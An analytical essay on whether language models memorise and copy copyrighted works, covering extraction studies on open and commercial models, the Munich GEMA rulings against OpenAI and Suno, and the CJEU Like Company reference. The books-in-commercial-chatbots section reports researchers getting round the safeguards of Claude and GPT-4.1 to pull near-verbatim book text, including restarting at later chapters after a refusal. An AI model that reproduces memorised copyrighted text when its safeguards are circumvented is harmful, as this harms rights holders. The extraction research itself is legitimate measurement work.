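GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. The researchers then tried a different kind of prompt and recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about 200 dollars. They estimated that further queries would produce over ten times as many. The training that made the model a helpful chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. OpenAI told the Munich court that it adjusts its models after training partly to prevent such outputs (Rn. 83), so a chatbot's failure to produce a lyric is weak evidence that the lyric is absent from the model.

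The same paper gives context for GEMA's claim that memorisation affects at least 1 per cent of training data (Rn. 70). Earlier researchers had found roughly that rate in many models, but they had prompted each model with about 50 tokens of the text they wanted it to continue, while GEMA's lawyers gave only a title. The figure therefore does not mean that a model would reproduce one German song in a hundred when given a simple prompt.

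### Individual books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, because an average over a whole training set is of little use to someone who owns the rights in one work. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3. They took a 100-token passage from the start of each book, then another starting ten characters later, and so on to the end. This produced about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone.

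The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated its probability of producing exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Because the probabilities of the 50 tokens are multiplied together, a model reaches this threshold only if it gives the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 per cent.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book without random token selection.

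This supports GEMA on the principle, since a model can clearly hold an entire long work. But evidence that a model had memorised one book did not show whether it had memorised another, which Cooper and colleagues regard as a problem for class actions on behalf of all authors. GEMA faces a similar limit, because nine famous songs are poor evidence about the thousands of obscure ones in its repertoire.

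Exact matching also misses copies with small errors, although a court would still recognise the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, accounts for such copies by using a version of beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts.

### Comparison with texts the model has never seen

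Extraction studies need a control, because a capable model can sometimes predict text it was never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this effect can be, using OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Half came from entries in the training data and half from entries dated after training ended. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly.

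The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had been trained on and about 1.84 per cent of new passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was good prediction rather than memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 per cent for training passages and 0.04 per cent for new ones. The 0.04 per cent came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

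The same researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books, pairing each with a later book by the same author that could not have been in the model's training data. They used the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They had to remove quotations first. For example, the newer book paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had memorised.

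The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, although that book was also in its training data. This supports the Munich court's distinction between training on a text and memorising it.

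Much of the memorised text would never reach a user. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 per cent certainty. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, someone could reliably obtain only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 per cent if up to five tokens per passage may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore want researchers to call a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

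On these figures, how much of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as copied in Llama's weights depends heavily on the legal test. If the Munich court's remark on works that are hard to perceive (Rn. 189) is right, more than two thirds of the book could count. Under the test of Lemley and Cooper, who doubt that there is a copy when extraction takes thousands of attempts, the share would be well under a fifth.

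### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that keep their models' weights private also add safeguards, so results for Llama do not automatically apply to those models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening, then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order, so their figures probably understate what the models had memorised.

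The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok supplied the text without any attempt to get round their safeguards, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not. Claude also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and none could continue even its opening.

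The low figure for GPT-4.1, 4 per cent, covers only what this procedure recovered, and the weights may hold more. The model produced about 3,200 words, then stopped at the end of the first chapter and declined to go on. When the researchers started from the openings of later chapters instead, they could obtain other memorised passages.

Except for the four books that Claude produced almost completely, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the models had memorised the text recovered, and make no claim about the rest of each book. The Munich court did not limit its conclusions in this way.

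### Why models memorise some texts and not others

The main cause of memorisation that LG München I took from the research is repetition in the training data (Rn. 170). *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), a paper on when models use what they have learned, summarises earlier work as finding that a text's distinctiveness matters as well as its frequency. A distinctive line resembles few others, so training on other texts is less likely to lead the model to a different continuation.

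Larger models also memorise more. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 811,000 different memorised passages from the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, and about 1.28 million from the version with 6.9 billion. The three sizes of GPT-Neo showed the same trend. GPT-4 is far larger than any of these models, and the court noted that memorisation occurs mainly in large models.

The Pythia results give less support to GEMA's suggestion that OpenAI could avoid memorisation by removing duplicates (Rn. 70). Both sizes of Pythia also exist in versions trained on data from which duplicates had been removed. These versions produced about 838,000 and 1.31 million memorised passages, slightly more than the ordinary ones. The totals cover all kinds of text, so removing duplicates may still have reduced memorisation of the most frequently repeated passages. Repeated copies of a lyric can also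 remain in the data if they appear on pages that otherwise differ, such as a fan's blog post and a list of guitar chords.

German lyrics may be easier for a model to memorise than comparable English ones because there is less German text online. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research on multilingual models which found that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to show more memorisation. Nobody has shown this effect for these nine songs.

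Researchers still cannot predict from the training data alone which texts a model will memorise. Llama's developers trained it on both *Killer Instinct* and *The Da Vinci Code*, but extraction experiments produced very different results for the two books. A famous book is more likely to be memorised because people quote it all over the web, but developers cannot tell from this how many quotations lead to memorisation.

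### Whether 15 words are enough

The Munich court required matching text of "sufficient" length (Rn. 171) but gave no number. The lack of a number matters most for the four songs where the answers mixed one or two accurate passages with invented lines (Rn. 244–256).

Most of these passages are short by researchers' standards. Of the four, only the passage from "Über den Wolken", at about 75 words, is clearly longer than 50 tokens (about 38 English words), and none reaches the 100 words that Ahmed and colleagues required. But researchers set such high thresholds partly because they did not know what was in the training data, so they also needed a match to prove that the model had trained on the text. That proof was not needed here, because OpenAI had accepted that it trained on the lyrics.

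The prompts also differed. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model was given 50 tokens of a passage to continue, which makes a short continuation much easier to predict. GEMA's lawyers supplied only the title, so a model that has not memorised "36 Grad" would have to predict the whole chorus from the title alone.

Some of the matching words were in the question, though, because it included the song's title. All four lines from "Männer" begin with that word, which accounts for 4 of the 15 matching words. "Es schneit" also repeats its title and several short phrases. The table therefore leaves out title words and immediate repetitions, and assumes that a model without the lyric in its weights guesses each remaining word correctly one time in three.

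| Song | Matching words | Words left to guess | Chance of guessing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | 15 | 11 | 1 in 177,000 |
| "36 Grad" | 25 | 21 | 1 in 10 billion |
| "Es schneit" | 34 | 22 | 1 in 31 billion |
| "Über den Wolken" | about 75 | about 70 | less than 1 in 10³³ |

The assumption of one in three is rough, but the newer research gives it some support. The thresholds of 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ correspond to an average of 29 to 38 per cent per token. Llama reached that average only in the most predictable passage of each unseen book, with 50 tokens of context. Rhyme makes lyrics easier to guess than prose, but many German words consist of several tokens, and the model has to get all of them right.

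Even on these figures, coincidence is a poor explanation for three of the songs. The evidence for "Männer" is weaker than it first appeared, because leaving out the title raises the probability of a coincidental match from one in 14 million to one in 177,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one such match would be about one in 180. Memorisation is still a much more likely explanation for a famous song that was in the training data, but the court's statement that length and complexity rule out chance (Rn. 175) fits these four short lines least well.

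GEMA could have strengthened this part of its case without access to the weights. The method of Cooper and colleagues works with any way of scoring an answer, including the number of consecutive matching words. If N is the number of comparison songs that the model cannot have seen, and k is how many of them score at least as high as the disputed song, the test calculates

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Suppose GEMA had asked the chatbot the same questions about 99 German pop songs released after the training data ended, including recent ones by Grönemeyer. If no answer matched 15 consecutive words of the real lyrics, p would be 1 per cent, meaning that answers about a song the model had not memorised would match its lyrics as well as those for "Männer" at most once in 100 such tests. The comparison songs would have to resemble the disputed ones in style and length, and GEMA would have to check that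 they do not quote older lyrics.

The same test also identifies prompts that, like OpenAI's riddle, would work for any text. Cooper and colleagues used computer-optimised prompts to make Llama 2 13B output a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then did the same with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. Extracting a text with such a prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that the model memorised it.

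### Accurate choruses and invented verses

The 25 accurate words of "36 Grad" are not enough to establish that the weights contained the complete lyrics, as the court found (Rn. 203). In defending the outputs, OpenAI argued that the two answers containing this song's text should be assessed separately because they came from separate prompts (Rn. 104). The court treated the conversation as one output (Rn. 247). That is reasonable for deciding whether a reader would recognise the song, but the answers are better read separately as evidence of memorisation, because the model passed the test for the chorus and failed it for the verse.

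In its reasons on memorisation, the court does not discuss GEMA's explanation that random selection of tokens caused the errors (Rn. 42). That explanation is hard to reconcile with GEMA's other evidence that the probabilities for memorised text are often close to 100 per cent, and that the randomness mainly affects the interchangeable sentences before and after a lyric (Rn. 40, 43). If each token of a 40-token verse had a probability of 99 per cent, the chatbot would produce the verse without a mistake about two thirds of the time. The rest of the time, one would expect an occasional wrong word, and only rarely a wholly invented verse.

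A model that has memorised nearly all of a verse could still get it wrong in most of its answers if one token is much less likely than the rest. Suppose the first of 40 tokens has a probability of 60 per cent and the other 39 have 99 per cent each. The whole verse would be correct in about 40 per cent of the answers. In most of the others, the software would pick a different first word, and the model would continue from that word and might never return to the real lyric, so the verse could be entirely invented. Researchers obtained later chapters from GPT-4.1 by starting in a different place, which shows that a model can hold text it does not reach from the beginning.

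But random selection does not explain every invention. Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all four models, which removes the deliberate randomness. GPT-4.1 still answered requests for *A Game of Thrones* with invented prose that used the right characters and much of the right plot. The researchers found no near-exact passage long enough to count. This closely resembles an invented verse under the right song title. The natural explanation is that the model had learned what the book is about without memorising enough of its wording to reproduce it.

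Repetition within the songs may similarly explain the Munich outputs. For "36 Grad" and "Es schneit", the chatbot got the chorus right and invented verses. A chorus usually appears several times in a song, so each full copy of the lyrics gives the model several chances to learn it but only one to learn each verse. People are also more likely to quote a chorus on its own. The model could therefore have firmly memorised the chorus but not the verses, which would explain the outputs without sampling errors. "Über den Wolken" and "Männer" fit this explanation less well because the chatbot also reproduced all or part of the first verse. However, people often quote the opening lines of a famous song too.

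Neither account is proven for these songs. The pattern makes it doubtful that the weights hold all nine lyrics in full. A more careful finding would have covered only the passages the chatbot produced, though this would have changed little for the five songs with extensive matches.

### What token probabilities and access to the weights would add

The simplest test of GEMA's explanation is to remove the randomness from how the model chooses tokens. GEMA argued that OpenAI could have the software always choose the most probable token (Rn. 39). OpenAI answered that this can make a model repeat itself in loops, and that it does not use such a setting for the models behind the chatbot (Rn. 79). But the parties agreed that advanced users can set the temperature through the API (Rn. 19), so GEMA could have asked for the first verse of "36 Grad" at a temperature of zero. A correct verse would have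 supported GEMA's explanation, while another invented one would have shown that sampling was not the only cause.

The token probabilities available through the API (Rn. 23) would show more, because they also indicate how close the model came to producing the real lyrics. But they apply to the answer the model generates, so once the chatbot starts to invent a verse, they no longer show how probable the rest of the real verse was.

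Anyone with the weights can get round this by feeding the correct lyric into the model and recording the probability it assigns to each correct next token. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and a single pass gives a value for every token in the song. Cooper and colleagues examined whole books in this way.

For "36 Grad", such a test might show an average of 98 per cent per token in the chorus and 95 per cent in the verses. GEMA would then be right that the model had memorised the whole song. If the verses averaged 30 per cent, about the same as comparable songs the model had never seen, the finding of complete adoption would be unsupported for the verses. A result in between would show where the memorised text begins and ends, which could help to calculate damages.

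A low score would not prove that a verse is absent from the model, because a different prompt might produce it. The test also would not identify which weights hold a lyric, so OpenAI could still argue that no identifiable record exists. The test could settle how much of each song GPT-4 can reproduce, but not whether that should legally count as a copy.

GEMA had no access to the weights, but OpenAI could have run the test on its own models. If the test had shown that GPT-4 processes the verses of "36 Grad" like those of an unknown song, the court would have struggled to conclude that the model contained the complete lyrics.

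## How the view fared in GEMA v Suno and before higher courts

GEMA also had to prove memorisation from outputs in its second case. The defendant was Suno, an American company whose generator turns written instructions into finished songs. The case concerned the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". On 31 July 2026 LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop four things:

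1. copying the songs in the United States to train its models
2. copying them in Germany by storing them in a model's parameters
3. communicating them to the German public by offering the generator
4. copying and communicating reworked versions of them in its outputs

The court dismissed the rest of the claim but ordered Suno to pay all the costs. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* reports that Suno lost on most points.

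### Typing in the words to get the tune

To obtain the recordings, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, such as "Schlager" (German pop) for "Atemlos". They did not specify melody, harmony or rhythm (Suno, Rn. 26). They used 338 prompts, ranging from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos", and the generator makes two recordings per prompt (Suno, Rn. 24, 27). For each song, GEMA gave the court the recording that showed the infringement most strikingly (Suno, Rn. 35).

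Such prompts would have proved nothing against OpenAI, because they contain the whole lyric. GEMA still called them simple (Suno, Rn. 45, 54). That description is defensible only because GEMA was suing over the music, and the model had to supply the tune.

Suno answered that the words supply much of the tune too, since syllables, stresses and punctuation dictate the rhythm and the melodic contour (Suno, Rn. 71). GEMA said that the words affect only which syllables are stressed (Suno, Rn. 34). GEMA has the better argument here. Franz Schubert and Heinrich Werner both set Goethe's poem "Heidenröslein" to music, with different melodies and even different metres.

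The number of attempts is a more serious objection. GEMA's 176 prompts for "Atemlos" would have produced 352 recordings, from which it picked one. If a model had never been trained on the song and guessed each next note correctly one time in three, the chance that at least one of 352 recordings contained a particular 30-note melody would be about one in 585 billion. For a 10-note hook, the chance would be about one in 170, or 29 per cent if the model guessed each note correctly half the time. Selection therefore matters a great deal for a short phrase but hardly at all for a whole chorus.

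The court granted the second order for all six songs, thereby accepting that these recordings proved memorisation. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that a model copies a work if one can get the original out of it. The court again compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files and considered research on extraction.

Lemley and Cooper, who would find a copy only where extraction is easy, might hesitate over "Atemlos" if it really took 176 prompts to get a good match. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing songs, so the number may only reflect how long GEMA kept looking. The search was also inexpensive, since a 10-dollar monthly subscription covers 500 songs (Suno, Rn. 20), more than enough for all 352 recordings.

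### Why exact copies matter less for music

Unlike OpenAI, Suno agreed with GEMA that memorisation is a state of the model (Suno, Rn. 68). It also did not dispute GEMA's account of a model as a fixed function, though OpenAI had (Suno, Rn. 9–10).

Suno argued that GEMA had shown only "memorisation effects", meaning outputs that resemble a training example without copying it exactly, and that these do not prove memorisation (Suno, Rn. 68). It also argued that converting a recording into tokens loses so much detail that nobody could reconstruct any section exactly (Suno, Rn. 69).

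An audio token describes between 10 and 50 milliseconds of sound, including its volume and tone colour (Suno, Rn. 16). A 20-second chorus therefore has between 400 and 2,000 tokens. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of producing the exact sequence would be 1.8 per cent for 400 tokens and about one in 540 million for 2,000. The claim over "Big in Japan" concerns the composition, however, and a huge number of different token sequences can reproduce its melody, sung by a different voice or played on a different keyboard. The exact matching that researchers use for books would therefore badly underestimate how much music a model has memorised.

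Suno is right that similarity is weaker evidence than identity, because two disco songs may sound alike simply because they share a genre. As in OpenAI's case, GEMA could have tested this with songs released after the training ended.

Suno also argued that its parameters cannot hold even 1 per cent of the training data, and asked why a model with limited space would have kept these six songs (Suno, Rn. 67). The training set contained millions of recordings, so a model could hold far less than 1 per cent of it and still have room for six hits. The training data may well have included several versions of these songs.

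Both sides accepted that the model does not contain the original audio files as such (Suno, Rn. 18). The court found a reproduction anyway, as it had in OpenAI's case, where nobody claimed that GPT-4 contained text files.

### The conflict with Getty Images v Stability AI

According to The Freelance, the Munich court directly contradicted the Getty ruling. It did contradict that ruling in principle, because it again held that learned patterns can amount to a copy.

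The type of network does not explain the disagreement. Suno's generator combines a transformer, as in ChatGPT, with a diffusion model, as in Stable Diffusion (Suno, Rn. 9, 11). The judgment calls both together "the model", so it is unclear which one holds the tunes.

The evidence explains more of the difference from the Getty case. GEMA submitted recordings of six songs to the court, and a British judge with similar evidence would have to decide a question that Getty never raised.

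### German servers and the offer to the public

The Suno judgment is clearer than the OpenAI one about where the copying took place. Suno trained in the United States but keeps the model on servers in Germany so that German users get their songs quickly (Suno, Rn. 12, 25). The second order forbids copying in Germany "by storage in the form of parameters". On this view, a company copies the songs when it puts the finished model on a German server, even if another company trained it abroad.

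The third order is the most important addition. The OpenAI judgment dealt with making the lyrics available through the chatbot's answers, whereas GEMA argued against Suno that offering the generator is itself an infringement, because it gives the public permanent access to the model and the songs memorised in it (Suno, Rn. 51–52).

GEMA relied mainly on the right of making available to the public and, in the alternative, on the wider right of communication to the public (Suno, Rn. 62). The order uses the wider term, which suggests that the court granted the alternative claim. The choice may matter on appeal, because Suno's users receive a different recording each time, which fits the right of making available less well.

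This order also makes it less useful to move a model abroad, which OpenAI might do to escape the injunction on its weights. If Suno moved its servers to Austria, the second order would no longer cover the model, but the third would still apply because Suno would still be offering the generator to people in Germany.

A perfect filter might still help a defendant. Suno told the court that it had introduced a filter that reliably stops users from entering protected lyrics, and a procedure for reporting infringing songs (Suno, Rn. 73). GEMA replied that these measures did not exist when it sued, and that they prevent regurgitation but do nothing about memorisation (Suno, Rn. 37). GEMA's reply is a good answer to an objection against the second order, but it is less convincing for the third, since people who cannot retrieve a song hardly have access to it.

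### Training in the United States

GEMA had not challenged OpenAI's training copies, but it did challenge Suno's, even though they were made in the United States. To bring that claim in Munich, it relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which determines where collecting societies sue infringers. GEMA argued that the section also gives German courts jurisdiction over infringements abroad. Suno objected that the section's wording, purpose and history exclude cases with no connection to Germany (Suno, Rn. 39, 74–75).

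According to Conventus Law, the court agreed with GEMA, then applied American copyright law and rejected the fair use defence. The rule that let GEMA bring American training before a German court is for collecting societies, so a novelist or newspaper suing in its own name could not use it.

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the market. GEMA said all four favoured the composers. In its view, the model produced copies instead of something new, the songs were highly creative, their entire content reached the public through the outputs, and those outputs competed with the originals (Suno, Rn. 43).

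Suno relied on the two Californian rulings of 2025, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, which it said both found such training highly transformative. It argued that it used the recordings only to extract information about style and structure, and that the outputs could not infringe because GEMA's own representatives had requested them (Suno, Rn. 80). The last argument does not excuse the training, which ended before GEMA's staff entered their prompts.

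The Freelance says that the court spent 30 pages explaining fair use. The court's reading of American law does not bind any American court, and the leading American case on lyrics, Concord v Anthropic, is undecided. The finding may still last in Germany. The BGH does not review how lower courts apply foreign law, so the Munich Higher Regional Court would probably have the last word on it. Enforcing the order may be harder, since a German court can easily collect fines only from assets within its reach.

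Suno copied the recordings from YouTube by getting round the rolling cipher, a frequently changing code that hides the real address of each audio file (Suno, Rn. 13). The court concluded that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, as The Freelance reports. The text and data mining exception requires lawful access, so the court had a reason to refuse the exception that had not arisen in OpenAI's case. Suno's argument that nobody had declared an opt-out on YouTube (Suno, Rn. 66) was therefore largely irrelevant.

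The finding on training in GEMA v Suno rests on American law and on recordings that Suno had taken by circumventing a technical barrier. It has little bearing on a developer that trains in Germany on openly accessible pages and respects opt-outs. The Freelance, a newsletter for members of a British journalists' union, therefore goes too far when it sums up the case as holding that an AI infringes copyright when it "ingests" music.

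### Two rulings from one chamber

Conventus Law points out that the same chamber decided both cases and based the second judgment on the first. The Suno ruling therefore does not independently confirm the OpenAI ruling. The chamber had held in November that a memorised lyric is a copy, so it was unlikely to hold the opposite about a memorised tune in July unless Suno gave it a new reason.

GEMA was the claimant in both cases, and in both it cited the same 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues to show that the defendants should have known about memorisation. Neither company disputed that it had trained on the works, so the chamber has yet to rule on a model whose developer denies training on the works at issue.

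The second judgment shows that the chamber's reasoning is not limited to text, and that the chamber kept to it after hearing Suno's arguments. But the same judges made both German decisions, so the two are not independent support for the Munich view. No other European court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether weights contain copies, and Getty's appeal in London was still pending.

The court has so far only declared that Suno owes damages, and only for four of the six songs, although Rath (2026), in *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma*, reports that Suno has to pay them. GEMA did not claim damages for the other two songs, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", probably because one of their co-authors had not signed an agreement with it. Suno can appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce each of the four orders if it provides €150,000 in security,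 which is €50,000 less per order than in its case against OpenAI.

### OpenAI's appeal

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court under file number 6 U 3662/25 e. The court does not appear to have decided it by early December 2026. Its judges will probably be the first in Germany outside this chamber to consider the question.

The appeal court reviews the law afresh. It can also take further evidence, such as an expert's measurements of token probabilities, if it has specific doubts about whether the models contained the complete lyrics.

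If a higher court required more for fixation than the ability to generate a recognisable lyric, OpenAI would escape the injunction on its models, though probably not the one on outputs. Such a ruling would also undermine two of the orders in the Suno judgment. The order against storing the songs in parameters depends directly on the Munich view of weights, and the order against offering the generator depends on it to a large extent. The orders on training and outputs could stand without it.

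If the appeal court agrees with the chamber, developers will find it harder to dismiss the ruling as an outlier. Even then, other German courts could disagree until the BGH decides.

### Why the Munich court did not ask the CJEU

The Munich court could have asked the CJEU to answer the question for the whole EU. Any national court may ask the CJEU how to interpret EU law, but only a court whose decision cannot be appealed must do so. The Munich court declined GEMA's request for a reference in the OpenAI case because it had no doubt about the law and because Like Company v Google was pending (OpenAI, Rn. 309–312).

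The Munich court's lack of doubt is surprising, because it accepted in the same judgment that the law was unsettled (OpenAI, Rn. 233). Judges can be certain of something that scholars dispute, but that certainty will not be enough if the case reaches the BGH. A court of last resort can skip a reference to the CJEU on this ground only if the answer is so obvious that the CJEU and the courts of other member states would be equally convinced. Given the criticism of the Munich ruling, the BGH would find it difficult to say that about copies in weights. The Getty decision would matter little here, because British courts are no longer part of the EU system.

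The second reason has turned out badly. The CJEU had still not ruled on Like Company a year after the Munich judgment, and its Advocate General has advised it not to answer the questions on training. The refusal did help GEMA, which now has an enforceable judgment, because a reference would have delayed the case for a long time.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company is a Hungarian business that runs advertising-funded news websites. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no such pool, and a pool of those dimensions would hold almost twice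 that volume.

Like Company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the DSM Directive, which covers online uses of press publications, and claims no copyright in the articles. The Budapest Regional Court asked the CJEU four questions. Two are about whether training involves reproduction and whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The other two are about whether the chatbot's answers reproduce the articles or make them available to the public. The court did not ask whether a finished model contains a copy.

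Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the question about the exception "the billion-euro question" but considers its connection to the facts "spurious at best". Mezei and colleagues describe the reference as "factually murky". Both objections make sense, because an invented swimming pool is poor evidence that Google trained on an article. GEMA had good evidence that OpenAI trained on the songs, since the chatbot reproduced their choruses correctly.

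Advocate General Szpunar likewise called the training questions hypothetical. His passage on the trained model is weak authority for either GEMA or OpenAI, because he warns that he sometimes gives only a provisional view on hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases (point 3). If the CJEU follows his advice, its judgment will not decide whether a model's weights can be a reproduction.

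The opinion treats training and output as separate acts, although at the hearing he had seemed interested in treating them as one. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* calls that line of questioning "particularly problematic". Treating them as one act would have been closer to the view of Peukert, who criticised the Munich court for separating them.

Szpunar requires developers who rely on the mining exception to have lawful access to their training material, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The finding against Suno on its YouTube downloads is consistent with this requirement.

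His advice on outputs is more likely to affect the Munich cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks that when a chatbot retrieves an article, infringement of the reproduction right depends on whether it gained access unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether its answer merely reports facts or recognisably reuses the article's expression, to the point where readers no longer need the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not infringe on this test. The accurate answers in GEMA's case would seem much more likely to infringe, since someone who has received the lyrics of "Atemlos" does not need to look them up.

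Szpunar sets a higher threshold for making available than LG München I did. He would generally find an infringement where the original expression is *systematically* recognisable in the chatbot's answers. The Munich court thought it enough that users could retrieve a lyric, and it recorded no success rate for GEMA's prompts. On appeal, OpenAI could use Szpunar's threshold to argue that a few successful transcripts do not show a systematic practice, although GEMA could answer that it obtained further outputs for all nine songs.

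Szpunar would also hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A good filter would then count for more in deciding liability for outputs than it did before the Munich court, but this leaves open how the law should treat a lyric that stays in the weights. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online have implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots, much as the Munich court rejected OpenAI's consent defence.

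The opinion does not bind the CJEU, whose judges have only begun to deliberate. Their answers will concern press publishers, whose right exists to protect investment in journalism, so German courts would still have to decide how far to apply the same thresholds to songwriters.
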